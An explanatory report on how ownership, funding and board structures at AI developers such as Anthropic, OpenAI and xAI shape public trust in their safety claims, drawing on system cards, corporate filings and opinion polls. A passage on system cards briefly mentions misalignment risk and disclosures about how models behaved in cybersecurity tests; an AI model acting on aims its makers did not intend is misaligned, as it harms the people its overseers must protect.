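# How funders and ownership structures shape public trust in AI developers' safety claims

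## Why the owner matters when a safety claim cannot be checked

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly make safety claims, which are public statements about the safety of their models or conduct, or about the dangers of AI. They describe their models as safe enough to release, promise to hold back any that are not, and warn that AI could do catastrophic harm. Hardly anyone outside a company can test its claims, because the evidence is in private test results, training records and internal discussions. People therefore judge the company instead, which they can do partly by looking at who owns it, who funded it, who founded it and who can overrule its managers.

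People tend to confuse three questions: whether an ownership structure makes a company behave more safely, whether the public knows about the structure, and whether knowing about it changes what people believe. The answers can differ. A well-known board may increase public confidence a lot even if it has no power, while a board with real power to stop a dangerous product does nothing for public confidence if nobody has heard of it.

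### What an outsider can check

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "system card" describing a model's abilities and risks with its major releases. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two 2026 models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims that its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

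A reader with no access to the company can mostly just compare that rating with other statements. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for an earlier pair of models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because its summary gave alignment risk as "low" while the body said "very low". "Low" was therefore a mistake in one card and a considered rating in a later one, and readers know this only because the company told them. A patient reader can catch such a contradiction but can't tell from the card whether Anthropic ran the right tests, left out an awkward one, or would use "low" for a one-in-a-thousand chance. Anyone can try the public model, but ordinary use reveals almost nothing about rare and catastrophic behaviour.

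Outside tests give some help to readers who cannot check a claim themselves. In the same summary, Anthropic says that tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are consistent with another of Anthropic's assessments. This is useful to readers who trust METR, but METR needs the developer's cooperation to do its work, so readers also have to judge whether it is independent enough to trust.

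### Reassurances, commitments and warnings

Anthropic's rating is a reassurance, meaning a claim that a model or the company is safe enough. Developers also make commitments about what they will do and issue warnings about what AI could do. The owner's interest matters in a different way for each of these three kinds of claim.

A company that sells access to a model earns more if customers and regulators believe the model is safe, so it has an interest in reassuring them whether or not the model is safe. This is a conflict of interest, which exists when a speaker stands to gain from one answer, whether or not the gain has influenced the answer. The company's claim may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same claim from someone with nothing to gain, because a company with an unsafe model might have published it too. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"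 deserves a little extra belief. It is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that works against the speaker, and Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to invent it.

A safety commitment is a safety claim that promises future conduct, such as pausing development past a stated risk level. The owner gives up almost nothing when making the promise, and may gain staff, customers and goodwill. The sacrifice comes later, when a profitable model crosses the line and a rival is about to release something similar. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises in its Charter, the company's statement of principles, that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The sincerity of whoever drafted that promise matters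 less than who will control OpenAI when such a project appears, and what those people would lose by helping.

A company's warnings about its own business can benefit it, even though they seem plainly against its interest. Few companies tell investors that their line of business could end in disaster, but Anthropic did so in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed, and talk of catastrophic power also advertises a powerful product.

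A safety warning can also justify restrictions that hurt a developer's rivals. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added safeguards against using the model to develop other advanced AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's stated reason, a concern about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development". It treats this restriction as the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story, but defends the company's filters on cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the motive could be competition, safety or a little of both, and considers the restriction legitimate in any case. Knowing who owns Anthropic does not reveal the motive, because the owners gain from the restriction either way.

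### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This definition fits the reader of a system card fairly well. The paper traces trust to three qualities that people perceive in the other party, which are standard terms in research on trust: ability, or competence in the matter at hand; benevolence, or wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it; and integrity, or keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

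For a reader of Anthropic's rating, ability means that the testers knew how to find dangerous behaviour. Benevolence means that the company cares about the people a catastrophe would hurt, most of whom are not its customers. Integrity means that the company would have published a worse rating if the tests had produced one.

Ownership bears mainly on benevolence and integrity, because owners decide whose interests managers serve and can reward or punish them for candour. It has less bearing on ability, since a charity and a hedge fund can hire the same engineers. Where ownership does affect ability, the effect may be harmful. Gad Weiss, writing for ECGI, a European institute for the study of corporate governance, separates conflict problems, in which a company knows of a danger and puts something else first, from competence problems, in which nobody spots the danger. Handing control to disinterested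 outsiders helps with conflict problems but may worsen competence problems, because outsiders know less about the product than the founders and investors they overrule.

### What makes a promise credible

A commitment is credible if breaking it would harm whoever made it, or if someone else can enforce it. Breaking a safety commitment can damage a developer's reputation, but only if outsiders find out, and they may never find out if the developer quietly reinterprets its own risk threshold. Enforcement requires someone with the legal power to act, enough information to know when action is needed, and the will to do it.

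OpenAI has made both enforceable and unenforceable promises. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, agreed not to object to a restructuring of the company on several conditions, including that it adopt the Charter. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had fought the original plan, points out that the promise to stop competing and help a rival is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, and so does not legally bind it. Another condition gave a committee of the charity that controls OpenAI the authority to halt the release of a model, even one within the company's own risk thresholds. If the committee lets a dangerous release through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general can in principle intervene, but only if they hear about the danger in time.

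### Who can remove the directors, and who can sue

A company's directors supervise its managers and normally appoint the chief executive. Outsiders who want to know whether anyone can hold a developer to its word can therefore ask who may remove or sue the directors. The usual lawsuit is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

In an ordinary company, shareholders have the power to remove directors and to sue on the company's behalf. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated, holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors with or without cause, according to the law review article *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017). If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause. A shareholder needs only one share to sue on the company's behalf, known as a derivative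 suit, because Delaware sets no minimum holding, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of law teaching materials. In a young company, venture capital firms often hold the votes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these investors insist on board seats and, once they control the board, can hire and fire senior managers. Weiss notes that directors of an ordinary company can still defend spending on safety as good for its long-term value, and that courts would probably defer to them.

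A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Shareholders still elect and remove the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to benefit, and those people cannot sue. Only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, the directors win if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. The company must report on its purpose to shareholders at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report. PBC status therefore mostly protects directors who already want to pursue the public purpose, and gives a worried public very little power to hold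 them to it.

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the directors of a for-profit company. OpenAI is the leading example. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain reports that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but never more than a third of the board in twelve months. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the attorneys general do that for the public. The arrangement is weakened by overlap between the two boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical scorecard, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who can remove the company's directors are company directors themselves.

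Anthropic uses a purpose trust, a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for a stated aim instead of for named people. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special stock with which it can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees have no share in the company's profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By default, under the Delaware statute that Counsel Stack reproduces, an "enforcer" appointed by the trust document or a court can make the trustees do their duty. A general public interest does not entitle anyone to ask the court to appoint one. In Anthropic's case, the sceptical forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a passage in which the trust's own lawyers wrote that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce it. The trust's stated aim is the long-term benefit of humanity,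 but humanity has no representative of its own who can go to court to enforce the trust.

Founders usually keep control of a company through shares with extra votes. The company sells ordinary shares to the public while the founders keep most of the voting power, which lets them choose the directors. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Boards in such companies usually keep at least the formal authority to dismiss the founder as chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

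SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns his AI developer, xAI. SpaceX's 2026 listing left an 85.1% voting block with no end date (National Law Review, 2026) and rules under which only Musk can fire himself (Fortune, 2026). A shareholder needs 3% of the stock to bring a derivative suit, a stake that Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* values at roughly $37 billion.

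Companies can combine these forms, and Anthropic combines three. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), its trust picks four of the seven directors, and its founders decide the other three through a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The table uses the structures listed for each company by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, and adds changes up to late 2026.

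| Developer | Structure | Who can remove most of the directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust and founder control | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a for-profit company | Shareholders of Google's parent, Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes |
| Meta | For-profit company with founder control | Mark Zuckerberg |
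| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit company with founder control | Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | For-profit companies | Their shareholders or parent company |

### When trust and trustworthiness part

Trust in a company is different from its trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust, and people can easily trust a company more than its structure warrants. xAI became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, in 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute records that the company was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. Anyone reassured by the label after May 2024 was relying on a legal status the company no longer had.

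More often the structure exists but is weaker than it looks. Weiss contrasts formal control with the informal control of those who supply a company's money, talent and computing power. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. By Fan and Nguyen's account, nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Weiss suggests that safety-minded structures may be better seen as "PR instruments" that advertise a commitment without enforcing it. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a structure enforces a commitment or only advertises it. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies "[are] not required to make very much public" about how they govern themselves.

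People can also trust a company less than it deserves. A conflict of interest is a reason to doubt a claim, but it is not evidence that the speaker lied. A founder with absolute control may be unusually careful, and no impatient shareholder can overrule that care, but an outsider sees only the unchecked power and trusts the company less. A developer with an ordinary legal form may test its models scrupulously and get no credit for it. People who dismiss an accurate warning do not prepare for the danger, and a company has less reason to stay honest if the public believes its honest statements no more than a rival's dishonest ones.

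## How the public rates AI companies and their leaders

People who cannot check a safety claim rely on their opinion of the company, which pollsters have measured many times since late 2025. Most of the ratings are poor. They also vary so much with the wording of the question that AI companies rank above the federal government in one American survey and below it in another. Most respondents know very little about the companies they are rating.

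### A developer's survey of trust in developers

The AI developer Anthropic commissioned the largest of these surveys (Anthropic, 2026). Between November 1 and December 11, 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over from its online panel. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make the decisions about AI's development and use, and no institution on the list scored lower. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

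Anthropic included people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question in the other 85%, so not all of that group distrusted AI companies. People can also believe what a company says without trusting it to make decisions. Someone might accept everything in a system card and still think that a private company should not choose which risks everyone else runs. The heaviest users of AI seem to hold something like this view. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both for work and in their private lives trusted AI companies more than the public did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of Americans overall.

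Anthropic has a conflict of interest in measuring how far people trust AI developers, as it does when it rates its own models. The 15% figure embarrasses its industry, but publishing it is less clearly against Anthropic's interest than it first appears, because the figure covers AI companies as a group and Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its rivals. Its announcement ends by linking the results to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety tests and government power to block or recall dangerous systems. Public distrust of AI companies and support for regulation are convenient findings for Anthropic because they help it argue for those proposals.

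YouGov conducted the interviews, which limits how far Anthropic could have influenced the answers, though Anthropic still had a say in what to ask and publish. The large sample reduces the margin of sampling error to 0.6 percentage points, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who join online panels and everyone else.

The best reason to believe the 15% figure is that a pollster with less at stake got a similar result. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the American survey company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, 2026 who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Again, 15% chose the companies, while 49% chose the government and 35% were unsure.

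### Which brands gained and lost

Morning Consult, another American polling company, tracks thousands of brands every day by asking people whether they trust each one to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", with a fifth option for no opinion. A brand's net trust is the percentage of people who trust it minus the percentage who distrust it.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compared April 2026 with April 2025 and found that seven of ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States. xAI lost the most, 5.5 points, with the AI search company Perplexity and Meta AI close behind. Google's Gemini gained six points and was the only brand to rise consistently. Anthropic and Apple Intelligence gained a little over one point each.

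The table shows seven of the brands. The shares come from March and April 2026 and are rounded, so the net figures may be off by a point.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | −2.2 |
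| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | −1.5 |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | −5.5 |

OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic have almost identical net trust, although a charity controls OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and a body of trustees can appoint most of Anthropic's board. Many people trust Meta AI and nearly as many distrust it, while few people either trust or distrust Anthropic. Among people with an opinion, roughly 72% trust Gemini, 65% trust Anthropic, 58% trust OpenAI, 56% trust Meta AI and 45% trust xAI.

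The gains and losses do not correspond to ownership. Founders control both Google's parent company and Meta, yet Gemini rose six points while Meta AI fell five. OpenAI completed a much-publicised restructuring in October 2025, midway through the period, and lost 2.2 points. The ten brands lost an average of 1.4 points.

Laughlin has other explanations for the industry's decline. Average net trust fell from a peak of about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 by April 2026, amid bad headlines about layoffs that companies attributed to AI, chatbots' effects on mental health and privacy, and deepfakes. Gallup (2026), in a survey series with Bentley University, also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults. Even so, the share of Americans who reported using AI chatbots in Morning Consult's tracking rose from 31%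 in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

### How much the wording matters

AI companies as a group fared worse in Morning Consult polling than most of the individual brands. On May 6, 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults whom they could trust to use AI responsibly. AI companies had net trust of −14, better than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28).

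AI companies led the federal government by 14 points in Morning Consult's survey and trailed it by five in Anthropic's. The surveys were six months apart, but the difference in their questions probably explains most of the reversal. Morning Consult asked who would use AI well, and Anthropic asked who should make decisions about it. A person can doubt that officials would use AI well and still prefer that they make the rules.

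People give companies higher ratings when the question is less demanding. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 US adult citizens between February 18 and March 1 how much they trusted various groups to use technology responsibly. Technology companies did far better than AI companies had in Anthropic's survey, with 47% trusting them a great deal or somewhat and 46% trusting them not much or not at all. "Technology companies" includes firms that people have dealt with for decades, and trusting a company to use technology responsibly is a smaller commitment than trusting it with the future of AI.

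Trust also varies by income. In Morning Consult's May survey, AI companies had net trust of +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000. Partisan gaps vary by company, and Axios (2026) reports that companies with narrower gaps generally scored higher in the Harris Poll's annual reputation ranking. Anthropic came 15th of the 100 highly visible companies in that ranking, and the contrast with the 15% figure for AI companies as a class makes more sense given how few people have any opinion of Anthropic.

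### AI companies against other industries

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

Verasight asked Americans in June 2026 whether various types of companies do more good than harm. For AI companies, 27% said more good, 37% said more harm and 37% said about equal amounts. Oil and gas companies got nearly the same result, with 25% for more good and 40% for more harm. Social media companies did much worse, at 16% and 51%, and tobacco companies did worst, at 7% and 75%. Drug companies did better than AI companies, with 35% for more good and 31% for more harm.

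Morning Consult finds a smaller gap between the drug and AI industries. Of the 198 brand categories it tracks, AI has the tenth-highest average distrust among people who know the brands, at 25.5%. Prescription medicines are eighth, at 25.9%. The unpopularity of AI companies is thus fairly ordinary for a large industry whose products people use and worry about.

### The chief executives

The most negative figures concern individual leaders. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately That It's Almost Hard to* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an August 2026 poll by the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab, which asked more than 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. None of the nine technology leaders listed had the trust of even four in ten respondents.

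TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least when* (2026) reports that young people trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft most (35%), followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI (31%), Elon Musk (30%), Mark Zuckerberg (29%), Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet (26%) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (24%). Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir ranked last, with 81% distrusting him, according to Euronews (2026).

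Taken at face value, the results show that young Americans trust the head of Anthropic less than they trust Musk, even though Morning Consult finds more trust in Anthropic than in xAI. The answer options probably explain much of this. The shares who trust and distrust each leader add up to 100%, so the results have no category for people who had never heard of him. Most people asked whether they trust a stranger to be responsible with AI would presumably say no.

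Poll results look very different when people can say they have no opinion. In January 2026 Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a Morning Consult poll of 1,801 people (*TOP MC Trump Relationship to Big Tech topline*, 2026) that asked for overall opinions of Zuckerberg and Altman. In that poll, 49% viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably and 18% had no opinion of him. For Altman, 44% had no opinion, 30% viewed him unfavourably and 26% favourably. In the CNBC poll, 69% of young adults distrusted Altman. The age groups and questions differ, and a person can like an executive without trusting him on AI, but some of that 69% must not have known who he was.

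The same caution applies to the finding in Laughlin's report that only 12% of Americans agree that the leaders of AI companies are "generally credible and trustworthy". In the same survey, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

### What people know about the companies

In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology gave 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's panel a list of companies and asked which they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). Recognition was 96% for both Google and Amazon, 74% for OpenAI, 54% for the chip maker Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for DeepSeek and 15% for xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had made up, so respondents rarely ticked names at random.

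Products are better known than the companies that make them. In Verasight's survey three months later, 90% had heard of ChatGPT and 51% of Claude. Grok also got 51%, far more than xAI's 15%. Verasight listed Grok alongside the names xAI and Elon Musk, while Alvarez and his co-authors listed only the company. The product name also affects the rating. Net trust in ChatGPT among Americans is 18, about twice OpenAI's.

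A person can use ChatGPT every day without knowing which company makes it. Until they know the company, the identity of its owner, such as a charity or a trust, can't make any difference to them.

People who have heard of a company can still know little about it. Laughlin reports that 73% of American adults have no opinion about whether to trust Anthropic, compared with 80% for xAI and 44% for OpenAI. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies, 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers between March 23 and April 3. One question named six companies, most of them with their products, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

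Those who had opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy, surveillance and whether the companies put profit ahead of the public good. Several praised Anthropic for refusing to let the US military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Palantir and xAI drew the most criticism. YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open conversations with a non-representative sample of more than 1,100 US adults. Of these, 32% brought up corporate responsibility, including developers' intentions and profit motives, mostly in negative terms. People evidently care about the motives that ownership is supposed to govern, but they judge those motives by conduct and by famous names. Legal arrangements barely feature in Slingshot's or YouGov's summaries of what they said.

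People who know the smaller companies are not typical of the public either. Alvarez and his co-authors found that awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and 26 points higher among voters with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high school education or less. The 65% trust rate among people with an opinion of Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to what everyone else would think if they learned about the company.

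### Why ownership hardly shows in national ratings

The effect of a company's structure on its national rating is the share of people who know about the structure multiplied by the average change it causes in their opinion of the company.

If 5% of American adults had heard of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and hearing of it raised the share who trust the company by 20 percentage points among them, a very large effect, national trust in Anthropic would rise by one point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not reliably detect that change, though two surveys the size of Anthropic's just about could. The 5% is only an illustration, but if 47% of voters have heard of Anthropic, no more than 47% can know about its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

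A flat rating is thus no evidence that a structure fails to reassure the people who know about it. Those people may also have disproportionate influence, since they are likely to include regulators, investors, journalists and the engineers whom developers want to hire. A rising rating is likewise no evidence that a structure works. Anthropic's gain of 1.4 points could have come from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, its dispute with the military, a popular product or chance.

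Morning Consult found that net trust in ChatGPT ran from 3 in Canada and 11 in Britain to 73 in India and 80 in Nigeria. OpenAI has the same owners and board in every country, so they cannot explain the 77-point gap between Canada and Nigeria. To find out whether ownership affects trust, researchers would have to tell people about the owner and see whether their answers change, and none of these ratings comes from such a test.

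### Rating a company and believing its safety claims

A general rating has a second weakness, which would remain even if everyone knew who owned each company. It combines everything people feel about a company, including whether its product works, and safety claims are a small part of that. In Laughlin's report, Americans' most common favourable views of AI companies are that they make information easier to find (31%) and help medical and scientific research (30%). Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 13% that they are sincerely interested in limiting the harm. Someone may trust Gemini because it gives good answers while doubting what Google publishes about its dangers.

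People can believe a safety claim while distrusting the person who makes it. Slingshot Strategies read people Elon Musk's warning that AI is a "fundamental existential risk" to civilisation and asked whether they trusted him to manage that risk. Many thought the warning was right, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he was warning about. A general rating of Musk would record their distrust but not their agreement with his warning.

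In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asked whether AI developers put safety over profits, and 23% of respondents said yes. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey, 31% agreed that AI companies "prioritize profit over the public good". These figures cannot be read as a trend, because the first counts people who think the companies have good priorities, the second counts people who think they have bad ones, and many people in both surveys may have had no view. In Anthropic's survey, 44% put prioritising safety over growth among the three measures most likely to make AI benefit humanity, which is a wish rather than a judgement of the companies.

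Verasight asked Americans about the motives behind AI companies' proposals to regulate their own industry. It found that 43% think the proposals are mainly meant to benefit the companies by favouring established firms and blocking competition, while only 9% think the companies are mainly trying to protect the public. Another 15% see both motives equally, and 33% are unsure. The conflict of interest does seem to affect how people interpret a company's statements, even when they know nothing about its board or trust. A developer with an unusual structure has to overcome the assumption of self-interest, though most of its audience has never heard of the structure.

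Two questions that YouGov asked in autumn 2026 show the difference between a general rating and a safety question. In the United States, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked people to rate the leaders as a group, without reference to any particular claim. In Britain, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked about the companies' ability to control their models and stop anyone using them to hack confidential data. The British question concerns something that developers promise, but it is mainly about competence. A person could answer "none" while believing that the companies are honest and doing their best.

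Few pollsters have asked about a named developer's judgement of safety. Verasight asked Americans whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, Anthropic or the US government. Anthropic got 14% and the government 30%, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The question measured only relative trust, since respondents could not say they trusted both or neither.

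## Which kinds of owner people would trust with powerful AI

Since few people know who owns each AI company, some researchers have asked about types of organisation instead, such as a university, a nonprofit or a government. Respondents tend to favour scientific bodies and partnerships, and nonprofit status alone seems to add little trust. These are stated preferences, and someone who wants a charity to run an AI developer may still doubt that developer's claim that a model is safe.

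### Nonprofit status in two early surveys

For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) asked 2,000 US adults in June 2018 how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests. Each person rated five organisations, drawn at random from a list of 15, on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal). The list included "A non-profit AI research organization (e.g., OpenAI)". Anyone who hovered over that entry with a mouse could read that OpenAI was a nonprofit, backed by technology investors, that sought to develop safe AI.

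The nonprofit averaged 1.44, the same as "tech companies". The standard error of each average was about 0.03, so a true difference of much more than a tenth of a point is unlikely. University researchers and the US military tied for the highest average, 1.56, and about half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in them.

The tie may understate the appeal of a nonprofit. Respondents gave every named technology company a lower score than "tech companies" in general, so naming an example may lower trust, and the nonprofit entry named OpenAI. The nonprofit scored a tenth of a point higher than Google, which scored 1.34. But that advantage was tiny at best, and the description said OpenAI aimed to develop safe AI, which ought to have raised its score.

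A year later, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question of people who knew the companies much better. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. The researchers rated how far they would trust each organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape advanced AI. The table compares their average scores with the public's.

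| Organisation | US public, 2018 | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific associations | not asked about developing AI | 2.12 |
| International research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory | 1.42 | 2.08 |
| University researchers | 1.56 | not asked |
| US military | 1.56 | 0.73 (researchers working in the US) |
| OpenAI | 1.44 (as an example of a nonprofit) | 1.50 |
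| Microsoft | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | not asked | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Apple | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| Facebook | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | not asked | 0.69, 0.57, 0.50 |

OpenAI scored highest among the companies, but its leads of 0.07 over Microsoft and 0.15 over Google are within sampling error because only 99 to 134 researchers rated each company. Google scored 0.77 higher than Facebook, although both belonged to listed companies whose founders held most of the votes. DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, scored almost the same as Google. The researchers may have judged DeepMind by its owner, or they may have thought equally well of both.

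Facebook's reputation explains its low scores better than its legal form does. More than four in ten respondents to the public survey had no confidence in Facebook at all. The survey took place two months after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy involved in a leak of Facebook users' data. Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a 2017 pilot survey, before the scandal broke.

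OpenAI was a pure nonprofit when the public rated it. By the time the researchers rated it, it had announced a "capped-profit" arm to attract investors. It is now a public benefit corporation under nonprofit control. The two scores can't show whether the change reduced trust in it, because different people answered different questions.

The researchers rated scientific associations and international research bodies highest, though Zhang and colleagues note that these play a fairly small part in developing AI. An organisation is easier to trust if it has never had to choose between releasing a profitable product and delaying it out of caution. The public's confidence in universities may also have become more partisan than the 2018 average suggests. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 found that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they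 trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

Whom people trust with AI may also matter less than expected for whether they want it at all. Zhang and Dafoe found that confidence in companies, governments or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI. In a later and much larger analysis, *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. They found that optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI, while the role of trust in institutions varied by country.

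### Partnerships and "none of the above"

Respondents to the 2018 survey could express confidence in several organisations. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) required their respondents to choose one. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, an American research organisation, and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

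Respondents first rated how important it was that someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave it six or more and 48% gave it ten. They then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems from seven options, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above.

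"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who picked another answer, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government got moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as declining to give an opinion. Some people surely used it that way, since the list had no "don't know" option, but others may have distrusted every candidate, which is a strong opinion. The two groups would react very differently to a developer that advertised a new ownership structure.

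For each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, and their odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. The regression controlled for age, sex, income and views about competition with China. The people who follow safety claims most closely are therefore probably also the least willing to leave AI to a private firm.

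The choices did not include a nonprofit, even though the earlier question had given "a non-profit organization" as an example of a responsible overseer. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether Americans would prefer OpenAI's or Anthropic's arrangement to an ordinary company.

The moderate support for the US government is compatible with the support Verasight found for giving it the final say in safety disputes, because people can want the government to settle disputes without wanting it to operate AI. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say, though a Republican president was in office.

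### Why openness counted for more than performance

Respondents in these surveys had to imagine whether "private firms" meant careful companies or reckless ones. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) instead described how invented companies behaved. They used a vignette experiment, in which people judge short descriptions whose details the researchers vary systematically.

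The company descriptions covered five traits, which Prissé and colleagues took from a framework that builds on the view of trust as a judgement of ability, benevolence and integrity. Each trait had three versions, roughly good, middling and bad, which made 243 possible companies. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore, recruited through Telegram groups, each rated 40 of the companies for trust. The first 13 ratings were practice, though participants did not know that, so the analysis used the other 27 from each person, or 16,200 in total.

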